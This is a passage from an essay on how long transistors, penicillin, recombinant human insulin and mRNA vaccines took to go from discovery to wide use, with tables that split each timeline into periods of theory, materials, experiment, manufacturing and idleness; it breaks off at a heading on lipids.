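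Even experts misjudged how fast silicon would improve. Frank Dukat, who managed transistor products at Raytheon, wrote in May 1956 that silicon transistors would always cost more than germanium ones unless someone found a cheap way to purify silicon. By the end of the decade the industry preferred silicon.

The remaining problem was reliability. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Silicon Dioxide Solution*, Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian start-up, shipped its first hundred silicon transistors to IBM in July 1958 at $150 each. Some later failed because specks of dust or solder inside the metal can had reached the exposed junctions. Workers began tapping the cans with pencil erasers and throwing out any transistor that short-circuited.

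Jean Hoerni, a theoretical physicist at Fairchild, had already thought of a remedy. Manufacturers grew a layer of oxide on the silicon, cut openings in it for the doping impurities, and then stripped it off because they thought it was dirty. Hoerni proposed leaving it on to protect the junctions. He demonstrated a working "planar" transistor in March 1959. At first only a few in every hundred worked. When 3 in 100 work, a manufacturer has to pay to make about 33 transistors for each good one, compared with two when half of them work. Fairchild fixed faults such as pinholes in the oxide, and sold its first planar transistor in April 1960.

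Military customers made planar transistors worth producing while yields were still low. The builders of the Minuteman nuclear missile's guidance system insisted on planar transistors. Time's *Transistor Transition* reported in the late 1950s that industrial and military buyers took a third of semiconductor units but accounted for two thirds of their value. These buyers would pay for reliability, which pocket-radio makers could not do.

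### Which date counts as deployment

The transistor was deployed gradually, with no single event comparable to Hiroshima for the atomic bomb. Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing arm, put transistors into telephone equipment in 1952, and by 1954 transistors had replaced tubes in hearing aids. But only 3.6 million transistors were sold in 1955, while new entertainment equipment alone used roughly 250 million tubes a year. In 1962, Nelson noted that tubes still outsold transistors by about two to one in dollars.

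He also argued that the transistor's main effect was to make new products possible, especially compact computers. Almost all new American airborne navigation, bombing and fire-control systems used transistors by then, as did all satellite computers. A reasonable end point is therefore 1960, when reliable planar transistors came onto the market and designers of missiles and computers were coming to depend on them. If consumer goods matter more, 1954 is also defensible.

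The first working transistor came 22 years after Lilienfeld's Canadian patent filing, and use on a significant scale came after about 35. Dating the underlying phenomenon is harder because there are two candidates. According to *History of Semiconductor Research*, physicists knew by about 1885 that a metal point on certain crystals passes current more easily in one direction. Counting from then, the working device took at least 62 years and significant use at least 75. But physicists recognized the injection of minority carriers only in the experiments that produced the transistor, and counting from those experiments, the intervals are zero and 12 years.

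### The calendar, share by share

| Period | What set the pace | Share | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1925 to 1931 | No theory of how semiconductors conduct | Theory | 6 |
| 1931 to March 1942 | Impure materials, and little effort to build an amplifier | Materials, partly idle | 10½ |
| March 1942 to April 1945 | Purifying germanium and silicon for radar | Materials | 3 |
| April 1945 to December 1947 | Failed field-effect tests and surface research | Experiment | 2½ |
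| December 1947 to July 1951 | Single crystals and zone refining | Materials | 3½ |
| July 1951 to April 1960 | Making transistors reliably, then changing to silicon | Manufacturing | 9 |

Purity and process control limited progress for about 75 per cent of the time between semiconductor theory and mass production. That figure includes the decade after 1931, which is debatable. Metallurgists were improving silicon by the late 1930s, but mainly for radio detectors, and a company determined to have a solid amplifier could have pushed them harder. If those years count as idle, the figure falls to about 45 per cent. Either way, purity and process control were the limit for the whole period after December 1947. Nelson found that Bell Labs spent more on turning the transistor into a product than on the research that produced it.

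Some of the manufacturing delay still came from failing to use good ideas. Hoerni wrote down the planar process in December 1957, but Fairchild was struggling to make simpler transistors and did not pursue it for about a year. Once he had a working device, the company took another 13 months to put one on sale.

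## Penicillin: from a 1928 observation to wartime supply

Certain moulds produce penicillin, which kills many of the bacteria that cause pneumonia, blood poisoning and infected wounds. Like the material needed for transistors, it was hard to purify and to make in quantity. Alexander Fleming published his discovery in 1929, but for the next ten years hardly anyone tried to turn it into a drug. A team at Oxford took it up in 1939, and less than five years later the Allied armies in Normandy had supplies of it.

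### A mould on a culture plate

Fleming was a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London. On 3 September 1928 he came back from holiday and looked through old culture plates of staphylococci, the bacteria that cause boils and abscesses. Mould had contaminated one plate, and the bacteria near the mould were dissolving. He grew the mould in broth, filtered it, and named the filtrate penicillin. A good sample stopped staphylococci from growing even when he diluted it 500-fold or more.

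Bacteriologists had known since the 1880s that one microbe can suppress another. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), Fleming suggested that this familiarity had put people off studying the effect. He was more struck that penicillin did not harm white blood cells, which fight infection. Every other antiseptic he had tested killed these cells more readily than it killed bacteria.

Fleming's other results were less encouraging. *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium* (Fleming, 1929) reports that penicillin killed slowly. In one test, a strong dose reduced staphylococci from 27 colonies to 23 after two hours and to 5 after four and a half. The broth also lost most of its power within two weeks at room temperature. Fleming injected a healthy rabbit and a healthy mouse to check that penicillin was safe, but he did not test whether it cured an infected animal. The paper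 suggests applying penicillin to infected areas or injecting it into them, but it gives much more space to using penicillin to isolate the bacillus then associated with influenza. Penicillin does not harm that bacillus, so Fleming could add it to a plate to clear away other bacteria.

### Why ten years went by

Fleming's assistants, Stuart Craddock and Frederick Ridley, tried to purify penicillin but produced only crude solutions. Penicillin is an acid, so in acidified water its molecules carry no charge and pass easily into a solvent such as ether, leaving many impurities behind. But acid also destroys penicillin, and so does the long heating chemists would normally use to evaporate the liquid afterwards. Fleming's paper made purification harder by reporting that penicillin did not dissolve in ether, although his assistants had found that it did. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery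 and Development of Penicillin* records that Harold Raistrick, a London biochemist, also tried and failed to purify it.

In 1930 Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, used penicillin to cure newborn babies of eye infections, according to Henry (2019) in *Etymologia*. Hardly anyone followed this up. Fleming made a few trials on patients, with results that were "favourable" but "nothing miraculous". He recalled that when a suitable patient turned up, he usually had no active penicillin to hand.

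Fleming blamed the delay partly on a lack of chemists and partly on medical opinion. Most doctors had stopped expecting any chemical to cure bacterial infections inside the body. The sulfa drugs changed their minds in the second half of the 1930s (Gaynes, 2017, *The Discovery of Penicillin*). Howard Florey, the Australian pathologist who led the Oxford team, put more weight on organization, arguing in *Penicillin* (1945) that earlier work had achieved little because chemists and biologists had not worked on it together.

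It is harder to say whether a good team could have succeeded in 1929. Florey remembered the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi telling him that year that chemists could already extract any natural substance if they had a quick test for it. Fleming had such a test, since he could measure a sample's strength overnight on a culture plate. In 1936, two American scientists crystallized gliotoxin, another mould product that kills microbes, four years after one of them had reported its effect, though it proved too poisonous to use as a drug. But the Oxford team relied on freeze-drying and a form of chromatography that were both new. A serious attempt in 1929 might have taken several years, but most of the decade's delay still looks avoidable.

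### Eight mice at Oxford

Ernst Chain, a biochemist in Florey's department, came across Fleming's paper while looking for antibacterial substances to study. The department already had the mould, because Florey's predecessor had requested a sample for an unrelated project and a colleague had kept it alive. Chain later said that they had not thought of medical use at the start, although Florey mentioned it in his grant application to the Rockefeller Foundation, which gave $5,000 a year.

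Norman Heatley, another biochemist, found a way to extract the penicillin. The team chilled the broth to slow the penicillin's breakdown, acidified it, and quickly moved the penicillin into a solvent. Heatley reasoned that if acid drove penicillin out of water, alkali should bring it back, so he shook the solvent with slightly alkaline water. The penicillin moved back into the water, which the team then removed without heat by freeze-drying. This left a brown powder that was probably more than 99 per cent impurities.

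On 25 May 1940 Florey injected eight mice with a lethal dose of streptococci. He left four untreated, gave two a single 10-milligram dose of penicillin powder, and gave the other two repeated 5-milligram doses. By half past three the next morning all four untreated mice were dead and all four treated mice were alive, though one died two days later. In July the team repeated the test with 50 mice. All 25 untreated mice died within 16 hours, and 24 of the 25 treated mice were alive ten days later.

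Although the experiment needed few animals and little time, Fleming might well have failed if he had tried it in 1929, because the decisive test probably depended on at least some purification. A 10-milligram dose contained 40 to 50 "Oxford units", the team's measure of strength. The broth one British firm was producing in 1942 had 9 units per millilitre, so matching that dose would have required injecting about 5 millilitres at a time, ten times as much as Fleming gave his mouse.

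The team was also lucky in its animals. Penicillin is toxic to guinea pigs, and a trial on them might have ended the project.

### The first patients

A person weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse and needs far more penicillin, so Florey turned his laboratory into a small factory. Staff grew the mould in bedpans, milk churns and food tins, and processed up to 500 litres of broth a week.

On 12 February 1941 the team began treating Albert Alexander, a 43-year-old policeman with abscesses on his face and in his lungs. He improved within a day. The team recovered penicillin from his urine and gave it to him again, but after five days there was none left. He relapsed and died on 15 March. Florey then concentrated on children, who needed smaller doses. Three of the next four patients recovered, and the other, a boy of four, died of a burst artery after penicillin had cleared his infection.

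Nine months passed between the first tests in mice and Alexander's treatment, far less than modern rules for clinical trials would allow. The main obstacle was now the shortage of penicillin. A typical case needed about a million units, the amount in 111 litres of broth at 9 units per millilitre. Purification could lose two thirds of the penicillin, so treating one patient could take more than 300 litres.

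### Corn, melons and deep tanks

British chemical firms were busy with other war work, so Florey and Heatley flew to the United States in the summer of 1941. Officials sent them to an Agriculture Department laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialized in fermentation. There, Andrew Moyer replaced the sugar in the Oxford recipe with lactose and added corn-steep liquor, a waste product of starch-making. By 26 November the yield had risen tenfold, according to the Agricultural Research Service. The laboratory's staff tried corn-steep liquor in almost every fermentation because their job was to find uses for it, not because of any theory.

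Moyer's result helped persuade the drug companies, which Florey had spent the summer visiting with little success. Some executives feared that chemists would soon learn to synthesize penicillin and make any fermentation plant worthless. At a meeting in New York ten days after Pearl Harbor, George Merck heard the Peoria figures and said that if they held up, industry could make the kilogram Florey wanted.

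The mould needs air and grows as a skin on top of the liquid, so output depended on surface area, and one Canadian factory used 200,000 bottles. Growing the mould throughout a deep tank would save much space and labour, but Fleming's strain produced very little penicillin that way. Kenneth Raper's group at Peoria tested other strains and collected soil from around the world. The best strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria fruit market in 1943. Researchers elsewhere then damaged its genes at random with X-rays and ultraviolet light and kept the mutants that produced the most. According to UW–Madison, whose scientists made the ultraviolet mutant, industry received the strains free.

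| Mould and method | Units per millilitre |
|---|---|
| Early strain in deep culture | 3 to 4 |
| Early strain in surface culture | About 20 |
| Cantaloupe strain, after selection | 250 |
| X-ray mutant | 500 |
| Ultraviolet mutant | 900 |

Engineers at Shell meanwhile developed an extraction process that recovered up to 85 per cent of the penicillin. At that rate, about 1.3 litres of broth from the ultraviolet mutant could yield enough for one patient. The mutants came after the 1943 melon strain, so they probably contributed more to supply in 1945 than to supply for the Normandy landings.

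Deep tanks had to be stirred and cooled, and workers had to blow sterile air through the liquid without letting in other microbes. The air made the corn-steep liquor in the tanks foam heavily until the drug company Squibb found an additive that suppressed the foam. Pfizer, a fairly small New York firm, had a head start because it had been making citric acid in deep tanks since the 1920s. It ran a pilot tank in August 1943, bought a disused ice factory in Brooklyn in September and opened a full-scale plant there on 1 March 1944. The plant had 14 tanks of 9,000 gallons each, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*.

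### Rival firms under one board

In 1943 the War Production Board, which controlled American industrial supplies, took charge of the programme. It considered more than 175 companies and chose 21, which got priority for building materials. MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life* notes that penicillin researchers sometimes had to compete with the Manhattan Project for equipment. The government also relaxed antitrust rules so the companies could share technical information.

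The companies and the government spent about $30 million on 22 plants, less than 2 per cent of the cost of the atomic bomb.

| Year | American output, billions of units | Patients it could treat, at a million units each |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 1.7 million |
| 1945 | Over 6,800 | 6.8 million |

The American Chemical Society gives these output figures, and HistoryNet gives slightly different ones for 1944 and 1945. Britain made about 3.5 billion units in 1943. Gaynes writes that the American stock could meet the Allied forces' needs by September of that year. That seems too early, since the whole year's output would have treated only about 21,000 people. The big increase came the following spring. Time's *Penicillin Production* reported in 1944 that American plants made 100 billion units in May, 250 times as much as a year before.

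Florey said in 1949 that without American manufacturers there would not have been enough penicillin to treat all the severe British and American casualties in Normandy. June 1944 is therefore a good date for when penicillin was used widely enough to matter in treating the wounded. It is much less clear that penicillin affected who won the war. American civilians could buy it freely from March 1945.

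### A thousand chemists and no drug

While engineers were building fermentation tanks, chemists were trying to synthesize penicillin, which would have made the tanks unnecessary. Their hope was reasonable, because chemists had recently learned to make several vitamins more cheaply than anyone could extract them. *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983) traces the effort, which involved nine American companies and two universities under government contract, as well as British laboratories. The chemist John Sheehan later estimated that at least 1,000 chemists took part.

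Chemists had to work out penicillin's structure before they could plan a synthesis. The teams at Oxford and Squibb both missed at first that it contained sulphur, and Swann suggests they may have trusted earlier papers that said it had none. The molecule also contains a four-atom ring that breaks very easily, and Dorothy Hodgkin's X-ray work at Oxford confirmed this structure only in 1945. Merck made a trace of synthetic penicillin in January 1944 and Oxford did so two months later, but nobody could raise the yield enough to be useful. Sheehan achieved a full synthesis in 1957, but manufacturers still make penicillin by growing the mould.

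In hindsight, the effort to synthesize penicillin wasted a great deal of talent as far as the war was concerned. It probably did not delay supply much directly, since most of the chemists could not have helped with moulds or fermentation tanks. The expectation that synthesis would succeed may have done more harm. In 1941 Connaught Laboratories in Toronto turned Florey away partly because it thought a synthetic version would soon make a penicillin factory obsolete. But nobody could be sure in 1943 that fermentation would improve so quickly, and paying for both methods guarded against the failure of one, as Groves did with his rival uranium plants.

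### Where the sixteen years went

| Period | What set the pace | Share | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1928 to June 1929 | Fleming's tests and publication | Experiment | 9 |
| **June 1929 to September 1939** | **Almost nobody working on penicillin as a drug** | **Idle** | **123** |
| September 1939 to May 1940 | Purifying enough for the mice | Materials | 8 |
| May 1940 to June 1941 | Animal tests and first patients | Experiment | 13 |
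| June to December 1941 | Persuading American companies | Organization | 6 |
| December 1941 to July 1943 | Low yields, and too little drug for large trials | Manufacturing | 19 |
| July 1943 to June 1944 | Building plants and learning to run deep tanks | Manufacturing | 11 |

For 65 per cent of the total time, no one was working on the problem. Manufacturing took about 45 per cent of the 66 months of work, experiment 33, materials 12 and organization 9. Fleming's 1929 paper counts as both the phenomenon and the device concept, because it identified the mould, gave a test for its strength and proposed a medical use. From that paper, it took 11 years to cure mice and 15 to supply the Normandy landings. In *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics*, the Agricultural Research Service praises the short time between recognizing penicillin's value and making it widely available, which is fair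 only if that time is measured from the start of the work at Oxford.

Penicillin production did not have to wait for theory, since manufacturers were making billions of units before anyone had confirmed the drug's structure. Insight mattered at a few points, above all when Fleming noticed the contaminated plate and when Heatley thought of using alkali to extract penicillin. A cleverer chemist might have found Heatley's method in 1929, which could have saved more time than anything else in this history.

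After 1941, greater intelligence could have saved less time. Nobody could calculate which mould would grow well in a tank or what to feed it. The early surface cultures took 10 to 20 days to reach their best yield, so a researcher who waited for each result before choosing the next recipe could try only about two or three a month. Laboratories sped this up by testing many strains at once. Pfizer's plant took five months to build, even with top priority and an existing building.

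An earlier start would also have lacked the wartime push for production. Fleming pointed out that the factories were built when "ordinary economics are in abeyance", and a drug company in the Depression would have had much less reason to build them. If Oxford had done its work in 1930, doctors might have had small amounts of penicillin by the mid-1930s, but mass production could easily have taken longer than it did after 1941.

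## Recombinant DNA: from the first gene cloning to approved human insulin

Recombinant DNA technology lets people give a microbe the gene for a protein it would never make by itself, such as human insulin, whereas the companies that made penicillin had to find a mould that already produced it. Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) first cloned a gene this way in March 1973. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved insulin made by bacteria nine and a half years later, even though scientists had paused some of their experiments because they feared what they might create.

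### Cutting, joining and copying

A gene is a stretch of DNA in which the order of the chemical letters (A, C, G and T) determines the structure of a protein. DNA has two strands, with A always opposite T and C always opposite G.

Bacteria make restriction enzymes, which destroy foreign DNA by cutting it at particular sequences. Boyer's laboratory studied one called EcoRI, which cuts at GAATTC. In random DNA, a given six-letter sequence appears about once every 4⁶ = 4,096 letters, so most of the pieces are long enough to hold a gene or two. EcoRI cuts the two strands at slightly different points, leaving a short single strand, AATT, on each end. Any two pieces cut by EcoRI therefore have matching ends and stick together, whatever species they come from. Another enzyme, ligase, seals the join.

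Bacteria will not usually copy a loose piece of DNA, so the experimenter joins the gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. Calcium chloride makes a few bacteria take up the plasmid. Cohen's plasmid carried a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, so he could find those few by growing the bacteria on a plate containing the drug, which killed the rest. Each survivor multiplied into a colony with identical copies of the new gene. The bacteria make the gene's protein only if the gene sits behind a bacterial control sequence that switches it on.

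### The parts and the first cloning

Several laboratories discovered ligase, an enzyme that joins DNA strands, in 1967, according to *Drawing on the Past to Shape the Future of Synthetic Yeast Research*. In November 1969 Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford, proposed joining genes from different species and using bacteria to make products such as human hormones. In 1970 Hamilton Smith's group at Johns Hopkins University reported an enzyme that cut DNA at a specific sequence, and two other researchers found that treating bacteria with calcium could make them take up DNA. Stanley Cohen's group got the calcium treatment to work with plasmids in late 1971.

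In October 1971, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, to a plasmid. It published the method in 1972. Berg's student Janet Mertz had planned to put such hybrids into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the biologist Robert Pollack objected that this might spread a cancer-causing gene, and Berg suspended the work. In June 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to make the hybrids, using the enzyme EcoRI, but she sterilized them instead of cloning them.

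Cohen and Boyer planned their experiment at a conference in Hawaii in November 1972, the same month that three papers reported that EcoRI leaves matching ends on the DNA it cuts. By March 1973 they had cloned a gene for antibiotic resistance. Cohen had been trying something similar since May 1972, but he was breaking plasmids apart with a mechanical stirrer, which cut them at random. In *DNA cloning*, Cohen (2013) says that EcoRI was what he had been missing.

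If Berg had not suspended the work, Mertz might have cloned a gene about nine months before Cohen and Boyer. However, Cohen points out that inserting DNA where Berg's group did disrupts a gene the plasmid needs to copy itself. Cohen has a stake in who could have been first, but Mertz's thesis also reported that the plasmid was unstable.

### A pause and a set of rules

In the autumn of 1973 Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, showed that bacteria could copy frog DNA too. By then many biologists were worried about what else someone might put into bacteria. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists to stop giving bacteria types of antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and to stop joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids. It also advised caution with other animal DNA.

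The committee invited about 150 people to a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The participants agreed to replace the pause with precautions that depended on the risk of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They set containment levels from P1, which was close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which required the equivalent of a military germ warfare laboratory.

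### The race for human insulin

Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976 to make useful proteins with the new methods. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) compares Genentech with its two main rivals in the race to make insulin, Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and a UCSF group under William Rutter and Howard Goodman.

Both university groups worked with natural genes. They extracted messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that a cell uses to make protein, from insulin-producing tissue and used an enzyme to copy it back into DNA. University scientists liked this method because they could also use it to learn how genes work. But genetic material from human tissue might include unknown virus genes, so the NIH rules required a P4 laboratory for this work.

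Genentech paid Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope medical center near Los Angeles, to build a gene from ordinary laboratory chemicals. Chemists already knew the order of insulin's amino acids, the units that make up a protein, so they could work out a DNA sequence that would produce insulin. The P4 requirement did not apply to synthetic genes. According to Yi, Boyer chose this route partly to avoid the rules, and Riggs later said the controversy had changed the plan.

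Gene synthesis had only just become practical. Har Gobind Khorana's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced an artificial gene in 1976, after nine years of work by 24 postdoctoral researchers. Itakura cut the time to make a gene from years to weeks, partly by keeping a stock of ready-made three-letter units of DNA.

Riggs and Itakura wanted to start with somatostatin, a hormone with only 14 amino acids, while insulin has 51. The NIH had refused them a grant because it saw too little practical use in the work, so Genentech paid for it. In August 1977 their bacteria made somatostatin, the first human protein anyone had produced in bacteria.

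Insulin was harder because it consists of two chains. The team made a gene for each chain and put the two genes into separate strains of *E. coli*. They joined each gene to the gene for beta-galactosidase, a large bacterial protein, so that the bacteria made each chain attached to that protein. A single methionine, an amino acid, linked the chain to the protein, and a chemical that cuts at methionine then freed the chain. Insulin contains no methionine, so the chain stayed whole. On 24 August 1978 the team joined the two chains to form human insulin.

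Gilbert's bacteria were already making rat insulin. His group borrowed a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research centre, for a month to work on the human gene. Axel Ullrich of the UCSF group went to France, where the rules were slightly looser. Both trips failed, at least partly because the material they took had become contaminated. Stern thinks that Gilbert might otherwise have finished at about the same time as Genentech, but that Ullrich would still have finished later.

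### Replacing trainloads of pancreases

Eli Lilly, a drug company, had made insulin from animal pancreases since the 1920s. It was already funding the UCSF group when it signed a contract with Genentech. Genentech's *cloning insulin* reports that a pound of insulin took glands from 23,500 animals, and that Lilly needed 56 million animals a year. That is about 2,400 pounds of insulin a year.

Genentech's bacteria produced far too little insulin. They made each insulin chain, 21 or 30 amino acids long, attached to beta-galactosidase, which has about 1,000, so only 2 to 3 per cent of each combined protein was insulin. Genentech spent much of 1979 raising the yield, notably by replacing beta-galactosidase with a much smaller protein.

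The NIH guidelines also limited cultures to 10 litres, roughly the most an ordinary laboratory could handle. Irving Johnson, Lilly's head of research, complained that few scientists at Asilomar had thought about industrial fermentation and that the limit had never been reasonable. Johnson recounts in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* that Lilly asked for an exception in June 1979. The company got permission for 150 litres that October and for 2,000 litres in 1980. By early 1983 it was routinely using 10,000-gallon tanks.

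Lilly used 12 different tests to show that its product was human insulin. It also had to check that traces of bacterial protein would not cause immune reactions. To do this, it grew the production strain with the insulin-coding DNA removed, put the culture through the same purification, and tested what was left.

The first human trial began in July 1980 with 17 volunteers at Guy's Hospital in London, according to *100 Years since the Discovery of Insulin*. Lilly built plants in Indianapolis and Liverpool and applied to the FDA on 14 May 1982. The agency approved the drug, Humulin, on 28 October.

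### What the safety rules cost

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research lasted about seven months, since the NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules on the day the conference ended (Cook-Deegan, *Do Research Moratoria Work?*). Johnson and Stern both describe a two-year moratorium, which is true only if one counts until the guidelines of June 1976. The moratorium covered only some experiments, but Lilly also stopped its own work until after Asilomar, so the pause affected more research than the committee had requested.

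The delay is easiest to measure at UCSF. In early 1977 Ullrich cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH's director had not yet certified. He confirmed his success on 2 March, destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, and repeated the work after the NIH certified another plasmid on 18 April. His superiors announced the result on 23 May. The rules therefore cost this group less than three months, and perhaps nothing in safety terms, since the first plasmid turned out to be the safer one. (The repeat went so quickly that some people suspected the group had not done it as its paper described, Yi reports.)

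The P4 requirement was a bigger obstacle for Gilbert, but Genentech avoided it and finished first, so the requirement probably affected who won the race more than when the race ended. Genentech was still improving the bacteria during the roughly four months Lilly waited for permission to use 150-litre tanks, so the wait may not have delayed the drug at all.

The early pause is harder to judge. Its critics can point out that the feared accidents never happened. Cohen says scientists were guarding against hazards not known to exist, and that the public took their caution as a sign of real danger. If Lilly and others had continued their research in 1974, they might have found a way to make insulin a year or two earlier.

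However, Stern observes that related techniques improved considerably during the pause. New methods at Harvard and in Cambridge, England, made reading a DNA sequence about ten times faster, and Khorana finished synthesizing his gene. Genentech's route depended on cheap DNA synthesis, which hardly existed before 1976, regardless of the rules. The guidelines may also have prevented stricter regulation. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary moratorium, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Congress passed none of them, but it might have passed one if scientists had ignored the risks.

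The safety debate probably delayed human insulin by between a few months and a year. An estimate of two years looks too high because it assumes the chemistry would have been ready.

### Why insulin was quick

Insulin was an unusually easy first product. Its structure was known and its gene was small. Doctors had used animal insulin for 60 years, so they knew the doses and side effects, and they could see within hours whether a dose lowered a patient's blood sugar. Lilly mainly had to show that its product was pure and behaved like the insulin people already used. According to Stern, the experience with animal insulin reduced the regulatory burden. The FDA reviewed Lilly's insulin in five and a half months, though regulators later reviewed the first Covid-19 vaccines in only weeks.

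Insulin also had an established market. About two million Americans injected it, and Johnson estimates that their number was growing by 5 to 6 per cent a year, enough to double in 12 to 14 years. The supply of pancreases depended on how much meat people ate and had fallen sharply in the early 1970s. Lilly was already looking for a new source of insulin, whereas Florey had needed months to interest American companies in penicillin.

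Scientists chose insulin partly for these advantages, so its nine and a half years are a poor guide to how long a drug would take if nobody knew which protein to make or whether it would help. The medical gain was also fairly small. Diabetes on the Net judges the effect on diabetes care "certainly less than expected", since most patients had already done well on animal insulin. The new source mainly removed the risk of a shortage.

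### Thirteen years by share

If the starting point is the discovery of ligase in 1967, the first cloning took 6 years and approved insulin took 15. Counting from Lobban's proposal, they took a little over 3 years and almost 13. Approval is an early end point, because Humulin still had to win customers from animal insulin. By 1995 it had over 60 per cent of American insulin sales, so an end point based on market share could be up to 13 years later.

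| Period | What set the pace | Share | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1969 to November 1972 | Finding the right enzymes and getting plasmids into bacteria | Materials | 36 |
| November 1972 to July 1974 | Cloning bacterial and animal genes | Experiment | 20 |
| July 1974 to June 1976 | Moratorium, Asilomar and the NIH guidelines | Organization (disputed) | 23 |
| June 1976 to August 1978 | Building genes and getting bacteria to make hormones | Experiment | 26 |
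| August 1978 to July 1980 | Raising yields and moving to larger tanks | Manufacturing | 23 |
| July 1980 to May 1982 | Clinical trials, while Lilly built its plants | Experiment | 22 |
| May to October 1982 | FDA review | Organization | 5 |

Experiment accounts for 44 per cent of the time, materials for 23, organization for 18 and manufacturing for 15. If slow DNA synthesis was the obstacle from 1974 to 1976, organization falls to 3 per cent and experiment rises to 59. Theory has no share because Lobban had already set out the idea and biologists understood the genetic code. Several groups were working on each step almost as soon as it became possible, so there was no long idle period like the one before penicillin.

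Better ideas could have saved the most time before 1978, when bacteria first made human insulin. Someone who recognized EcoRI's usefulness when Boyer's group first isolated it could have cloned a gene somewhat sooner, and a faster way to synthesize DNA would have saved even more time. After that first insulin, it took another 50 months to raise the yield, build the plants, test the drug on patients and get it approved.

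## mRNA vaccines: three decades of research and the 2020 sprint

An mRNA vaccine causes the recipient's own cells to make a viral protein, whereas Genentech and Lilly used bacteria in tanks to make a human one. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and received US authorization 11 months later. But scientists had first gotten mice to make protein from injected mRNA in 1990, so most of the work was already done when the pandemic began.

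### Three obstacles

The messenger RNA (mRNA) in a Covid-19 vaccine carries the instructions for the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Cells near the injection take up the mRNA, make spike proteins for a short time and display them on their surfaces. The immune system responds with antibodies and T cells that also work against the real virus. The mRNA then breaks down.

Makers of older vaccines mostly grow viruses or viral proteins in living cells, and each product needs its own process. An mRNA manufacturer can use nearly the same ingredients and equipment for every vaccine and change only the mRNA sequence.

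The idea faced three obstacles. mRNA is fragile, and enzymes throughout the body destroy it. It provokes inflammation because immune cells respond to foreign RNA as they would to an infection. It also barely enters cells unaided because both the molecule and the cell's outer membrane are negatively charged.

### From frog eggs to mice

In 1984 Paul Krieg and Douglas Melton at Harvard used an enzyme from a bacterial virus to copy DNA into mRNA in a test tube. When they injected the mRNA into frog eggs, the eggs made the protein it encoded. Laboratories could now produce mRNA for any protein whose gene they had.

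Since 1978, researchers had been using fatty bubbles called liposomes to carry natural mRNA into cells. The biochemist Philip Felgner improved on these with a positively charged lipid that clings to mRNA. In 1989, Robert Malone used Felgner's liposomes to deliver laboratory-made mRNA to cultured cells (UCI News, *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines*, 2021). But the lipid had harmful side effects in animals.

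In 1990 Jon Wolff, Malone, Felgner and others injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, and the muscles made the protein it encoded. According to *Recruiting In Vitro Transcribed mRNA against Cancer Immunotherapy*, the team had included bare mRNA only as a control for a lipid formulation, but the bare mRNA worked. The team's own paper suggested using the method for vaccines. Three years later a French group gave mice mRNA for an influenza protein, and the mice produced T cells that could kill infected cells.

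Most of the field then moved away from mRNA. The 1990 paper had also reported success with DNA, and *A Comparison of Plasmid DNA and mRNA as Vaccine Technologies* suggests that researchers preferred DNA because they worried about mRNA's instability. DNA vaccines worked in small animals but did poorly in people, probably because DNA must enter the cell's nucleus as well as the cell. According to *mRNA-Based Personalized Cancer Vaccines*, most companies that had tried mRNA vaccines invested elsewhere in the 1990s because stable formulations cost too much. Academic researchers struggled too, including Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania who repeatedly failed to win grants for mRNA work.

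### Hiding mRNA from the immune system

In the late 1990s Karikó began working with Drew Weissman, an immunologist at the same university. They found that laboratory-made mRNA strongly activated dendritic cells, which detect infections and alert the rest of the immune system. At first they thought this would help a vaccine, but inflammation limits the dose a person can tolerate, and an activated cell makes less protein.

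RNA from mammals caused a much weaker reaction than RNA from bacteria. Cells chemically modify some of the letters, or nucleosides, in their RNA, and mammals do this far more than bacteria. Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues tested whether these modifications explained the difference in *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors* (2005). They made several versions of the same RNA, replacing one of the four letters in each with a modified form, such as pseudouridine in place of uridine. They added the versions to human dendritic cells and measured the inflammatory signals the cells released. They also tested them on human kidney cells engineered to carry one of three RNA-detecting receptors.

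Unmodified RNA activated all three receptors. All five modifications blocked the same two receptors, but only two modifications also blocked the third. In dendritic cells taken directly from blood, changing the uridine stopped the reaction, while changing the other letters made little difference. The effect grew with the number of modified letters. In an RNA of 1,571 letters, modifying three to six reduced the signal detectably, and modifying 14 to 29 cut it by about half.

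The team ran this experiment on cells in dishes and had not yet made a vaccine. Karikó and Weissman later showed that modified mRNA also produced more protein, including in mice. Moderna's and Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccines replace every uridine with a close relative of pseudouridine.

The Nobel Prize's *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications that enabled the development of effective mRNA* (2023) notes that the 2005 paper received little attention at the time. Someone could perhaps have found the answer sooner, since biochemists had known of pseudouridine since 1951. The receptor tests depended on then-recent discoveries, but a laboratory in the 1990s could probably have replaced uridine with pseudouridine in RNA and measured inflammation.

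### Lipids, disappointing trials and a stable spike

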